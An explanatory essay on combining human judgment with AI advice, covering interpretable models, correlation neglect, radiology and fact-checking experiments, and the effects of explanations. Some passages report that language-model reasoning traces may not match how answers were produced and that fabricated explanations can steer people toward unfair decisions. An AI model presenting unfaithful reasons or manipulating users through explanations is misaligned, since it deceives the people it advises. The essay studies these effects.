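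Rudin first argues that any explanation added to a model must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model perfectly would be the model. But an explanation can be incomplete without being wrong. For example, it can be true that changing question 19 would lower a score, even though this doesn't describe the rest of the formula. Her argument needs only the weaker claim that explanations can mislead, which she supports well. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a race-based imitation, like the one described earlier, to COMPAS scores and concluded, without good grounds, that COMPAS itself depended on race. Heat maps meant to show which parts of an image a classifier uses can be almost identical for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". Experiments are needed to show whether explanations help people in practice.

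### Accuracy

Rudin supports her claim about accuracy with several comparisons. Her three rules matched COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition, interpretable models did as well as black boxes, although the organisers had asked only for black boxes. When Rudin helped to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset, while interpreting the results and correcting the data brought significant gains. These comparisons do not show that a simple model could have replaced the score in Rodríguez's case, because Rudin's rules predict rearrest and his score concerned misconduct in prison.

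The program that found the three rules, CORELS, searches for the list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ set at 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. Searches like this can be very slow, but CORELS solved the Florida problem in under a minute.

Rudin also gives a reason to expect such models elsewhere. When data are limited, many different models may predict almost equally well. She calls these the Rashomon set and argues that a large and varied set probably contains a simple model. This is a good reason to look for an interpretable model, but it doesn't guarantee finding one, because a large set could contain only complicated models.

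The claim that interpretable models can be as accurate as black boxes is most convincing for tables of meaningful facts, such as age or past strokes. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks have an advantage with images, sound and text, so they build interpretable networks for these. One identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training photographs, and is roughly as accurate as the network it was adapted from. A user can see that it matched the heads of two birds, but not why it rated them as similar. The accuracy claim therefore holds for images partly because "interpretable" is used in a weaker sense, which also means that users can check less.

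### Large language models

All these comparisons date from before chatbots became common advisors, and they involve a defined set of possible answers. A large language model can take a doctor's description in ordinary words and respond to almost any question about it. No interpretable model can do all of this. Rudin's accuracy premise therefore does not currently hold for open-ended advice, and her proposed rule would not forbid using a black box for it.

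The premise may still hold for narrow questions. If a judge gives a chatbot only a defendant's age, sex and number of past offences, the chatbot has the same facts about the defendant as the three rules use, and Rudin's results suggest it has little room to do better than they do. Someone would have to test this on current models, task by task.

Designers can also combine a black box that extracts features with an interpretable model that makes predictions from them. Srinvasan and colleagues describe a system for detecting Covid-19 in which neural networks identify features of a chest X-ray, such as cloudy patches, and a decision tree uses them to make the prediction. It performed about as well as a single neural network. A language model could similarly turn a doctor's notes into a list of findings for an interpretable model to score. The doctor could then check each finding against her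 notes and follow the scoring, but not how the language model had read the notes.

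## How one-way advice can make a decision worse

A doctor who sees only "50%" from an AI may make worse decisions than she would with no AI, even if the 50% is perfectly calibrated and she is free to ignore it. Amin and colleagues explain this by distinguishing a signal's value to someone who uses it perfectly from what people lose by using it imperfectly.

### What a signal is worth

Suppose a decision maker knows nothing about individual cases and has to make the same decision in all of them. Let L₀ be the lowest expected loss she can achieve that way. The value of a signal S is how much she could lower that loss by making the best possible use of S:

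v(S) = L₀ − lowest expected loss of any decision rule that uses S

This value cannot be negative, because she can always ignore S and repeat the old decision. If the loss is the squared error of an estimate, v(S) is how much knowing S reduces the variance of the true state Y.

A doctor already has her own information, H. What matters to her is the marginal value of the AI's signal A, given what she knows:

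v(A|H) = v(A,H) − v(H)

This cannot be negative either, but it can be much larger or smaller than v(A), the value of the AI's signal on its own. An AI that reads the same X-ray as an expert may help a novice a lot but add almost nothing for the expert. It can also add much more than v(A), as with the rare disease described earlier, which becomes likely only if the doctor and the AI both flag it. One signal alone may not justify treatment, so v(A) and v(H) can both be close to zero while v(A|H) is large. Tests of an AI working alone measure v(A), so an AI that scores better on them will not necessarily help its user more.

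To get the full marginal value, the doctor would have to know how reliable she and the AI are, and how their evidence is related. Real people rarely know this, so they use some other rule and do worse than an ideal reasoner would with the same two signals. Amin and colleagues call the shortfall a behavioural penalty:

gain from advice = v(A|H) − behavioural penalty

For squared error, the penalty is the average squared gap between the person's estimate and the ideal one. For a choice such as whether to treat a patient, one can define it as the extra expected loss from using the signals imperfectly. Advice makes the decision worse when the penalty exceeds the advice's marginal value.

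### Counting the lab result twice

The doctor in the earlier example has odds of 12 to 9 from the lab result and the bedside sign, and the AI shows her 50%. Since the disease started at 1 to 9, the AI's evidence must have multiplied the odds by 9. If she assumes its estimate is independent of hers, she multiplies her own odds by 9 as well and gets 108 to 9, or 92%. The correct figure is 67%, because the AI's factor of 9 already includes the lab result's factor of 6. Since 92% is above her 80% threshold, she treats the patient when the correct decision is not to. Assuming that two estimates are independent when they rest partly on the same evidence is called correlation neglect.

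With the frequencies given earlier, 90 of every 1,000 patients have both the lab result and the record pattern, and 45 of those 90 are sick. The AI correctly shows 50% for all of them. But a doctor who double-counts will treat all 90, because she puts the chance of sickness at 82% for even those without the bedside sign, when it is really 43%.

Her 80% threshold means that treating a healthy patient counts as a loss of 4 and leaving a sick one untreated as a loss of 1. Without the AI, she loses 100 per 1,000 patients, because she treats nobody and 100 are sick. With the AI, she leaves 55 sick patients untreated and treats 45 healthy ones, for a loss of 235. The marginal value of the AI's signal is zero, since even all three findings together never raise the chance that a patient is sick above 67%, so the whole increase of 135 is behavioural penalty.

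Advice can also do harm when it contains useful information. If the threshold were 60%, treating a healthy patient would count as a loss of 1.5. An ideal reasoner would use the AI to pick out the 27 patients with all three findings and treat them, which would reduce the total loss from 100 to 95.5. The doctor who double-counts would treat 105 patients, for a total loss of 130. Ideal use of the AI's signal would reduce her loss by 4.5, but double-counting would add 34.5.

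### Why the number hides the overlap

The doctor's 92% would have been right if the AI had relied only on old records, but she cannot tell from a bare "50%" whether it did. Knowing that the AI had access to the lab result would not be enough, because the AI might have given it very little weight. She needs to know how much the result contributed to the 50%, and in the one-directional model she cannot ask. She could also easily take the AI's figure as confirmation because it is close to her own 57%, even though much of that agreement comes from one blood test that both estimates used.

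A formula that used only the two percentages would have the same difficulty. Heydari (2026), in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, cites a 2025 proof by Peng and colleagues about yes-or-no predictions. The proof shows that no fixed rule for combining two parties' predictions can guarantee a better result than both parties in every setting, even if both parties' predictions are calibrated.

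### Three patterns as the AI improves

Amin and colleagues also ask what happens to someone who neglects correlation as the AI gets better. In their model, the world contains many small clues to a quantity Y. The person averages the clues she has seen, and the AI averages the clues it has. The information overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has:

λ = clues that both have / clues that the AI has

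Precision is one divided by variance, so a signal built from more clues is more precise. Let τ₀ be the precision of what everyone knows at the start, τ_H that of the person's signal and τ_A that of the AI's, and let T be the sum of all three. The expected squared errors are then:

- Person alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_H)
- AI alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_A)
- Person who neglects the overlap, with the AI: 1/T + 2λτ_A/T²

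If the signals really were independent, the assisted person's error would be just 1/T. The extra term comes from their overlap, partly because the AI has less to add and partly because she counts the shared clues twice.

The table shows who does best at three levels of overlap, with τ₀ and τ_H both set to 1. The numbers are the AI's precision, so an AI at 1 is as good as the person.

| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
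|---|---|---|---|
| Low (25%) | Never | Below 2.56 | Above 2.56 |
| Intermediate (60%) | Below 0.4 | 0.4 to 1.21 | Above 1.21 |
| High (85%) | Below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

Below 50% overlap, most of what the AI contributes is new, so even a weak AI helps. At intermediate overlap, a weak AI mostly repeats what the person already knows and makes her decisions worse. A better AI helps her, until it is so good that her double-counting makes the result worse than the AI's own answer. With these settings, above 75% overlap the two should not work together in this way, however good the AI is.

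The harm in this model is fairly small. With these settings, advice raises the person's expected error by at most 12.5%. The doctor's loss more than doubled because she had to make a yes-or-no choice, and a wrong estimate pushed many patients over the threshold at once.

### Does automation have to win?

In every row of the table, the AI eventually does best alone. Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is unavoidable if AI keeps improving and people do not learn to use it better. The condition about learning matters because a person who combined the signals perfectly would add whatever clues the AI lacked, and so would always be worth keeping. Training, or a display that separated new evidence from old, would therefore postpone the point at which the AI does better alone.

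The argument also assumes that overlap stays fixed as the AI improves. Amin and colleagues defend this by supposing that the AI draws its clues at random from a pool it can access, such as web text or medical records. As it draws more, the proportions of familiar and unfamiliar clues stay roughly constant. They accept that overlap would change if the AI gained new sensors, or if people turned their attention to different evidence. A developer could also lower overlap by training the AI to predict what people miss.

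The argument also assumes that the AI can become precise enough to cross the threshold, but their own account of the pool gives a reason to doubt this. An AI cannot use more clues than its pool contains. Suppose that 40% of the person's clues are in the pool and make up 25% of it. The pool is then 1.6 times the size of all her clues together, so the AI's precision can never exceed 1.6. It would need 2.56 to do better alone, so the assisted person always stays ahead, even though she never stops double-counting. For automation to win with her clues still making up 25% of the pool, the pool would have to include at least 64% of what she knows. It is therefore plausible that automation is inevitable for work that leaves most of its evidence in records, but much less plausible for work that depends on what people see and hear on the spot.

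### Radiologists and an AI that outperformed most of them

The most detailed evidence of correlation neglect in professionals comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in 2023. In this study, 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Depending on the experimental condition, they saw the X-ray alone, with the patient's clinical history, with the AI's probabilities, or with both. Some radiologists read the same cases under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. The AI, CheXpert, dates from 2019 and used only the image.

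Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the experimenters measured accuracy by agreement with a panel of five specialists. By that standard the AI outperformed 78% of the radiologists. Given one X-ray with a condition and one without, it ranked them correctly 85% of the time. An ideal combination of the AI's and the radiologists' assessments would have been right 88% of the time.

When the radiologists could see the AI's predictions, their estimates moved 18% closer to those predictions but became no more accurate on average. Clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced their error by 4%. The AI's predictions improved the radiologists' accuracy when they were confident that a condition was absent, and reduced it when they were uncertain. Seeing the predictions also tended to reduce accuracy when the radiologists' own unaided judgment was confident that a condition was absent.

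Agarwal and colleagues then looked for the updating rule that best fitted these estimates. It had two faults: the radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its prediction as independent of their own reading of the same image. As a formula,

log(final odds) = 0.88 × log(own odds) + 0.26 × log(AI's factor)

where the AI's factor is how far its prediction moves the odds from the condition's usual rate. An ideal reasoner would use weights of 1 and leave out of the factor anything she already knew.

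The earlier example shows how these faults interact. If the doctor uses the radiologists' weights, hearing "50%" moves her from 57% to about 70%, close to the correct 67%, because giving the AI too little weight almost cancels the double-counting. But suppose the next patient has the lab result and the bedside sign without the record pattern, and the AI shows 25%. The only new information in that answer is that the pattern is missing, which halves the odds, so she should go down from 57% to 40%. Instead, because 25% is above the 10% at which everyone started, she takes it as evidence of disease and goes up to 63%.

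Something similar happened in the experiment. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, seeing it raised the radiologists' estimates on average, although an ideal reasoner would have lowered theirs. The experimenters calculated that someone who neglected the overlap would update in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings. In those readings, the AI did increase the average error, by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another 25.1%, where they expected a clear benefit, it reduced the error by 0.095. In the rest, where theory allowed either result, the error rose by 0.032. Weighted by frequency, these changes almost cancel out, which explains how an accurate AI could strongly influence the radiologists but do little to improve their average accuracy.

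The radiologists had learned beforehand that the AI used only the X-ray, and had seen its output for fifty example patients. They still seem to have neglected the overlap between its evidence and their own, which suggests that a general description of an AI's inputs does little to prevent double-counting.

Given this behaviour, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that it would be best to let the AI decide some cases and radiologists the others, mostly without showing them the AI's prediction. That advice is based on averages, though, and 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI. Later analyses of the data disagree about how easy it is to predict who will improve. Agarwal and colleagues report that Yu and colleagues (2024) found that experience and unaided accuracy did not help predict this, whereas Martin (2026) found larger gains among radiologists who judged their own accuracy more realistically.

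### Fact-checkers with a language model

A follow-up with a newer AI gave a more favourable result. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) asked members of the public, who could search the web, to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. In the first round, in July 2024, all 1,501 participants also saw a calibrated probability from GPT-4o, which had no internet access. Another 2,000 people took part in September, each judging eight statements under each of five arrangements. The arrangements differed in what people saw of the AI's probability and in whether the AI decided some cases itself. The table shows four of these arrangements, with the AI alone for comparison.

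| Arrangement | Correct |
|---|---|
| People without the AI | 68.9% |
| People who see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI decides where it is confident, people decide the rest without it | 74.7% |
| AI decides where it is confident, people decide the rest with it | 74.9% |

One-directional advice clearly helped in this experiment, as Amin and colleagues' model predicts when overlap is low. People's unaided judgments correlated only weakly with the AI's, at 0.13 among true statements and 0.20 among false ones. The experiment did not measure λ itself, so it matches the model only loosely.

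Yet the assisted people were slightly less accurate than the AI alone. They did better than the AI when its confidence was low, getting 62% right where it gave a probability of 50%, but they too often overruled it when its confidence was high. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this almost entirely to participants' overconfidence in their own information. In the first round, 29% of the statements that participants called definitely false were true. The radiologists had instead given the AI's evidence too little weight, so people can be reluctant to follow an AI for different reasons.

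Advice also changed how hard people worked. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance. Amin and colleagues' model omits this effect because it treats the person's information as given. An AI that discourages people from looking can shrink H, although the effect on accuracy in this experiment was modest.

The last two rows of the table differ by only 0.2 points, which is within the margin of error. Once the AI handled the cases where it was confident, showing people its probability in the remaining cases made almost no difference. The researchers also estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. The best arrangement would still send a substantial share of statements to people, though far fewer than before, and would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone.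 This estimate assumes that people would respond to a stronger model's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's.

### A meta-analysis of 106 experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

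Results varied widely by task. According to MIT Sloan, where the research took place, combining people and AI was most promising for creating content and for tasks where people already outperformed the AI.

Arithmetic may explain part of that second pattern. Suppose a person accepts half of the correct advice she needs and a fifth of the wrong advice she should reject. If she is right 80% of the time and the AI 70%, the formula for team accuracy given earlier, from *Beyond AI advice*, puts the team at 82.2%, better than either alone. If those accuracies are swapped, the team reaches only 79.2%, slightly worse than the AI alone. She accepts advice at the same rates in both cases, but she keeps her own answer unless the advice persuades her, so the team does better when she is more accurate than the AI.

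Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis were done before people commonly used chatbots for advice. Big Medium's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* notes that only three of them divided a task between the person and the AI according to their strengths. The review by Gomez and colleagues, which covers much of the same period, found that most set-ups were one-directional. The average shortfall is therefore mainly evidence about one-directional advice rather than fuller exchange.

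More recent work has not overturned the result. *Addressing the Synergy Gap* reported in May 2026 that people and AI together still rarely outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a response to the meta-analysis, argues that researchers should pay more attention to whether people learn. Amin and colleagues' prediction of automation also depends on whether people learn, and a single session with unfamiliar advice gives people little chance to do so.

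A hospital mainly wants to improve on its present practice, so outperforming both the human and the AI alone may also be the wrong standard for it. Heydari describes MASAI, a trial of breast-cancer screening in which an AI helped decide whether one or two radiologists should read each scan and helped them detect cancers. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each scan without AI. Radiologists in the AI-supported group had 44.3% less reading to do and found cancers at a similar rate, and a follow-up in 2026 found that AI-supported screening missed fewer cancers without raising more false alarms. Because the AI both allocated the work and gave advice, the trial does not show how much the advice contributed. It also did not test the AI alone.

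If relying on the AI erodes people's skills, comparing their assisted and unaided performance can also mislead. In Heydari's illustration, people's assisted performance falls from 90 to 85 while their unaided performance falls from 80 to 70. The apparent benefit of the AI grows from 10 points to 15, even though decisions have become worse.

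## Adding explanations to one-way advice

An AI could help the doctor avoid double-counting by showing how it reached its answer. If it showed alongside "50%" that it had multiplied the odds by 6 for the lab result and by 1.5 for the record pattern, she would know to multiply her own odds by only 1.5, because they already include the lab result.

The advice is still one-directional because the explanation only adds to what the AI sends. If the doctor knows that the record pattern partly reflects how her hospital codes admissions, she can discount it herself, but the AI will still show 50%.

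### What an explanation shows about one output

Few explanations are as convenient as that list of factors. The table shows how four common forms might look in the doctor's case.

| Form | What the doctor might see | What she learns about this output |
|---|---|---|
| Feature weights | Bars giving the lab result 82% of the weight and the record pattern 18% | Which inputs moved the AI most, but not whether they should have |
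| Similar cases | Four past patients with the same findings, two of whom had the disease | Which patients the AI treats as comparable, but not why |
| Confidence score | "Do not treat: 50% chance of disease" | How often such patients turn out to be sick, if the score is calibrated, but no reason for it |
| Written reasons | A paragraph about the lab result and the patient's history | A case for the answer in ordinary words, which may differ from how the AI reached it |

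Each weight in the first row is the logarithm of one of the two factors, divided by the sum of both logarithms. Logarithms turn factors that multiply into weights that add up. For text, the weights usually appear as highlighted words. The weights often come from LIME or SHAP, two methods that estimate each input's contribution to a prediction after the model has made it.

### The case for explanations

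The argument for adding explanations is that they show the AI's reasons, and that people can judge whether those reasons are good and will make the effort to do so. People would then follow good advice and reject bad advice.

Early experiments seemed to support this, because people decided better with an explained recommendation than alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) that the AI in these studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have helped them, whether or not they understood its reasons.

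Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). About 100 people completed each version of each task. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation consisted of highlighted words or phrases. For the logic questions, the researchers wrote short justifications based on a test-preparation book.

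On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence, but no explanation, reached 89%, so they achieved complementarity. Adding an explanation gave 88%, which was not a significant difference, and explanations also brought no significant gain on the other two tasks. Highlights chosen by a person did no better than those from LIME, so poor explanations are unlikely to be the whole problem.

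For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. If an AI is right 84% of the time, a one-point gain in accuracy on its correct answers offsets a loss of about five points on its wrong ones. An explanation that only makes people agree with the AI more often can therefore look helpful with a very accurate AI and useless or harmful with a weaker one. For book reviews, however, the explanation improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes were easy to spot.

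### Convincing reasons and real ones

Rudin objected that explanations added afterwards can misdescribe the model. Language models still have this problem. Many now generate a long "reasoning trace" before they answer, but the trace does not always match what produced the answer. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also show users something closer to a summary of the trace.

People are poor judges of whether an explanation is genuine. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), participants saw a language model's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems, with various kinds of explanation. When they saw the model's actual reasoning trace, they said in 57% of cases that it helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said the same in 83% of cases when they saw an argument that a different model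 had written afterwards.

Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, found that someone could steer people's decisions by manipulating the AI's explanations. They first recorded how 272 people responded to AI predictions, with feature weights as explanations, in four tasks: predicting a person's income, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, detecting biased text, and detecting toxic text. They used these records to train a small neural network to predict people's decisions. They then searched for the weights most likely to produce a chosen decision, requiring only that the weights still add up to support for the AI's prediction. The search started from random numbers and used no information about how the AI worked, so the resulting weights did not reflect how it had reached its prediction.

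In one version, Li and Yin altered the explanations to steer people toward unfair decisions, such as predicting that every Black defendant would reoffend and no white defendant would. New participants saw the altered explanations with the same AI predictions that other people saw with ordinary LIME or SHAP weights. The new participants made significantly less fair decisions on at least one measure in three of the four tasks, yet they rated the altered explanations as transparent and useful as the other group rated the ordinary ones.

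In another version, Li and Yin aimed for more accurate decisions, and accuracy rose significantly in three of the four tasks. The target was a formula's combination of human and AI judgments, so the weights in effect gave people a better recommendation indirectly. People made better decisions with invented reasons than with estimates of the real ones, which weakens the case for explanations. A hospital that measured only its doctors' accuracy or satisfaction could not tell whether its explanations were honest.

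### Checking the answer instead of the reasoning

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that the value of an explanation for a single decision depends on whether it lets the person verify the AI's answer, and that its faithfulness to the AI's reasoning matters little. In their main example, an AI reports that a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person has to solve the maze herself or trust the AI blindly. If the AI draws the path, she can trace it in seconds, regardless of how the AI found it. This check can confirm the AI's answer but cannot refute it, since a drawn path that runs through a wall does not prove that no other path exists.

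Fok and Weld contrast this with a film review that begins by praising the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. An AI wrongly classifies the review as positive and highlights the praise. The highlights may show exactly what influenced the AI, and praise is a sensible reason to call a review positive, but the person still has to read to the end to check the answer. An AI can also give a right answer for a bad reason, and the person may then reject both.

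Fok and Weld list 29 tests of explanations from earlier studies. In the five tests where they judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, people working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. The same happened in only three of the other 24 tests, and in those cases people did just as well without explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations when the results were already known. Tasks with checkable answers, such as mazes and trivia questions, may also suit teamwork for other reasons.

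If the theory is right, explanations are of little use to a judge, who can't verify from anything the AI displays whether a defendant will reoffend. But explanations may be useful even when they don't allow verification. The doctor can't verify from the factors of 6 and 1.5 that her patient is sick, but she can see which part of the AI's evidence is new to her. It is uncertain whether doctors would use such a display properly, since the radiologists in the earlier experiment neglected the overlap even though they knew that the AI had used only the X-ray.

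### Making the effort

An explanation can help someone catch an AI's error only if they look at it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways of getting people to look. Their 199 participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested replacements, with the estimated carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of each. In a quarter of cases it missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else, an error participants could have noticed by comparing its list with the photograph.

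Some participants saw the advice and explanation immediately. Others had to decide before seeing the advice, click a button to request it, or wait 30 seconds for it. These three designs, which Buçinca and colleagues call cognitive forcing, were meant to interrupt a quick, automatic response.

When the AI was wrong, people who saw everything at once followed its advice on which ingredient to remove 64% of the time, and chose correctly only 8% of the time. With forcing, people followed it 48% of the time and chose correctly 27% of the time. This was a clear improvement, but people with no AI chose correctly 49% of the time on the same meals.

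Across all meals, forcing made almost no difference to how often people found the right ingredient (57% against 56%), so it must have lowered their accuracy by a few points when the AI was right. Participants also found the forcing designs more complex, and people who enjoy mental effort benefited more from them. Every version with an AI included explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether the explanations themselves made people rely on the AI too much.

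More recent attempts to prompt reflection have had mixed results. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) asked 108 people to answer questions about meals for managing diabetes, first alone and then with an AI. People were about as easy to mislead as to help. They abandoned a correct initial answer 46% of the time when the AI was wrong, and corrected a wrong one 42% of the time when the AI was right. Showing confidence levels improved accuracy, but questions from the AI meant to make people think did not improve it significantly. Only 18 participants received each kind of support, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

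Links to sources let people check a chatbot's answer, but *Show me the evidence* (2026) notes that few people in earlier studies inspected them. *Is That Clear?* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which sources did help people reject a language model's wrong answers, while explanations increased reliance on the model. Both also made people less willing to ask follow-up questions, which might have revealed mistakes.

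### Written reasons from language models

Most older experiments used highlighted words or lists of weights as explanations. Language models can write fluent reasons for almost any answer, including a wrong one. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict someone's income bracket or whether a student would pass a course. All participants saw predictions from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that was right roughly 70% of the time. Some also saw its written reasons, in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

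Giving reasons did not significantly change accuracy, whatever their style. But people followed the AI more often when it gave neutral reasons than when it gave only a prediction. An exploratory analysis suggested that much of the extra agreement was in cases where the AI was wrong, even though participants learned the correct answer after every case. Extremely persuasive reasons increased reliance less than neutral ones and slowed people down, perhaps because they sounded exaggerated.

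Palod and colleagues studied people who could not easily check the AI's answers. They gave high-school graduates eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam and selected the AI's answers so that half were wrong. Each group of 25 saw a different kind of explanation.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
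| The full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that both reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is correct. That description fits the one-sided arguments better, because the full trace increased acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. Arguments for and against helped people reject wrong answers the most, but each percentage is based on only about 100 judgments, so a gap of seven points could easily be due to chance.

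*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a much better result for written explanations, on LSAT questions. People who saw a language model's explanation along with the AI's prediction answered 72.5% of questions correctly, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the prediction. They accepted the AI's answer more often when it was right (89.2% against 62.5%) and answered correctly more often when it was wrong (47.5% against 27.5%). These figures imply that the AI was right on about 60% of the questions, roughly 12 percentage points below the people who saw explanations.

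Fok and Weld's theory is one way to reconcile these experiments. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check an argument against the text. No written argument can settle whether a student will pass a course, and Palod and colleagues deliberately chose problems too hard for their participants. But the theory does not explain why Bansal and colleagues found no benefit from explanations on LSAT questions, or why explanations by experts raised accuracy only to 55.5% in the 2026 experiment. Length may matter, since Bansal and colleagues kept their explanations to two sentences.

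The AI in these exam experiments also made many more mistakes than leading models now make on such questions. When an AI is almost always right, people can do well by accepting all its answers. An explanation then has to help them notice rare errors, which is harder to test and probably harder to achieve.

### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that the recommendation itself causes much of the trouble, because people fixate on it. He compares two hypothetical friends. Bluster always gives an opinion and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and offers evidence for and against it, without telling you what to choose. Miller wants decision aids to be more like Prudence and calls this approach evaluative AI.

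His example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions, which narrows seven possible conditions down to three. If a doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, the tool lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for it, and the asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against. The doctor can then examine the other two conditions in the same way. This is usually still one-directional, since she chooses what to look at but cannot change the tool's assessment of any condition.

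Miller bases the proposal partly on research into how experts decide. In one study of trainee anaesthetists, those who fixated on their first idea did badly, but those who kept an open mind did not do much better. The most successful formed an early hypothesis and then looked for evidence against it. Miller accepts that people might ignore an AI's evidence just as they ignore its explanations, and that weighing several options takes more effort. He therefore recommends the approach for important decisions that people make infrequently and have time to consider.

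Showing the evidence without a recommendation would suit the doctor in the running example well. If the AI listed its factors of 6 and 1.5 but no total, she wouldn't see the 50% and mistake it for an independent opinion. But someone who can't combine the evidence well would lose information without the recommendation. When an AI combines evidence better than its user, doing so may be most of the help it can offer.

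In *Beyond Recommender*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found signs of this trade-off. They asked 140 people to sort short news items into business, entertainment or politics, which people could do alone with about 80% accuracy. Participants answered, received help from an AI in one of three roles, then answered again. As a recommender, the AI gave its answer and highlighted the words for and against it. As an analyst, it highlighted the words for and against every category and marked the two most likely categories, without recommending either. As a devil's advocate, it showed only evidence against the person's first answer, even when the AI's own answer was the same.

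When the AI was 90% accurate, people did significantly better with the recommender than with the other roles. When it was 65% accurate, they did best with the analyst, although its lead over the recommender was not statistically significant. The analyst and the devil's advocate both reduced over-reliance on this weaker AI. The devil's advocate also led people to doubt correct answers, and they were reluctant to keep using it. The experiment gives only weak support for using an analyst in medicine or law, because the task was so easy and each group had little more than 20 people.

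The devil's advocate is also a borderline case for the influence test. The person's first answer determines which evidence the AI displays, but it doesn't change the AI's assessment of the news item.

Ma and colleagues suggest that an AI could recommend an answer when it is confident and provide analysis when it is not. Bansal and colleagues had already tested a similar AI, which always gave a recommendation but added the case for the other answer when its confidence was low. People agreed with it less often in those cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. They also had to find the right answer themselves to benefit from doubting the AI.

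## Bi-directional exchange, in which the person can inform and correct the AI

In the bi-directional model, the doctor can tell the AI about the sign she saw at the bedside, information that even an AI that shows its reasons would otherwise lack. She can also ask how the AI reached its answer, or object to the answer or the reasoning behind it. The table shows what a well-designed AI could do with each kind of message in the running example.

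| What she sends | Example | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| A missing fact | "She has the bedside sign." | Doubles its odds and moves from 50% to 67% |
| A question | "What evidence did you use?" | Lists its factors of 6 and 1.5, and stays at 50% |
| A correction of the conclusion | "I make it 57%." | Asks what her estimate is based on, since it can't tell how much of it is new |
| A correction of a reason | "That record pattern partly reflects how we code admissions." | Cuts the pattern's factor from 1.5 to 1.2 and moves to 44% |

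The doctor can now reach the correct 67% in two ways. She can ask which evidence the AI used and apply only the factor that is new to her, or she can tell the AI about the bedside sign and let it do the calculation.

Once she has added the sign, the AI has all her evidence, and she should adopt its 67% estimate unchanged. If she treated that estimate as independent and combined it with her own 57%, she would arrive at 96%. Being able to inform the AI therefore doesn't prevent double-counting and can make it worse, because everything she tells the AI adds to the information they share.

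The AI can make the same mistake. If it treated her "57%" as independent evidence, it would count the lab result twice and raise its estimate from 50% to 92%. A conclusion alone is easy to send, but it is the least useful of these messages unless she says what she based it on.

A person can also supply background knowledge that applies to many cases. In an example from Srinvasan and colleagues, a program has to predict which of two labels each point on a chart has, and can do little better than guess. A geographer then supplies a map showing that all the points with one label are port cities, and the program can now label every point correctly.

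They also describe how a person can correct the AI's reason with a counterexample. If the AI's rule is too general, she shows it a case that the rule covers but gets wrong. If the rule is too specific, she shows it a case that has the same answer but that the rule doesn't cover.

### Signs that a message was understood

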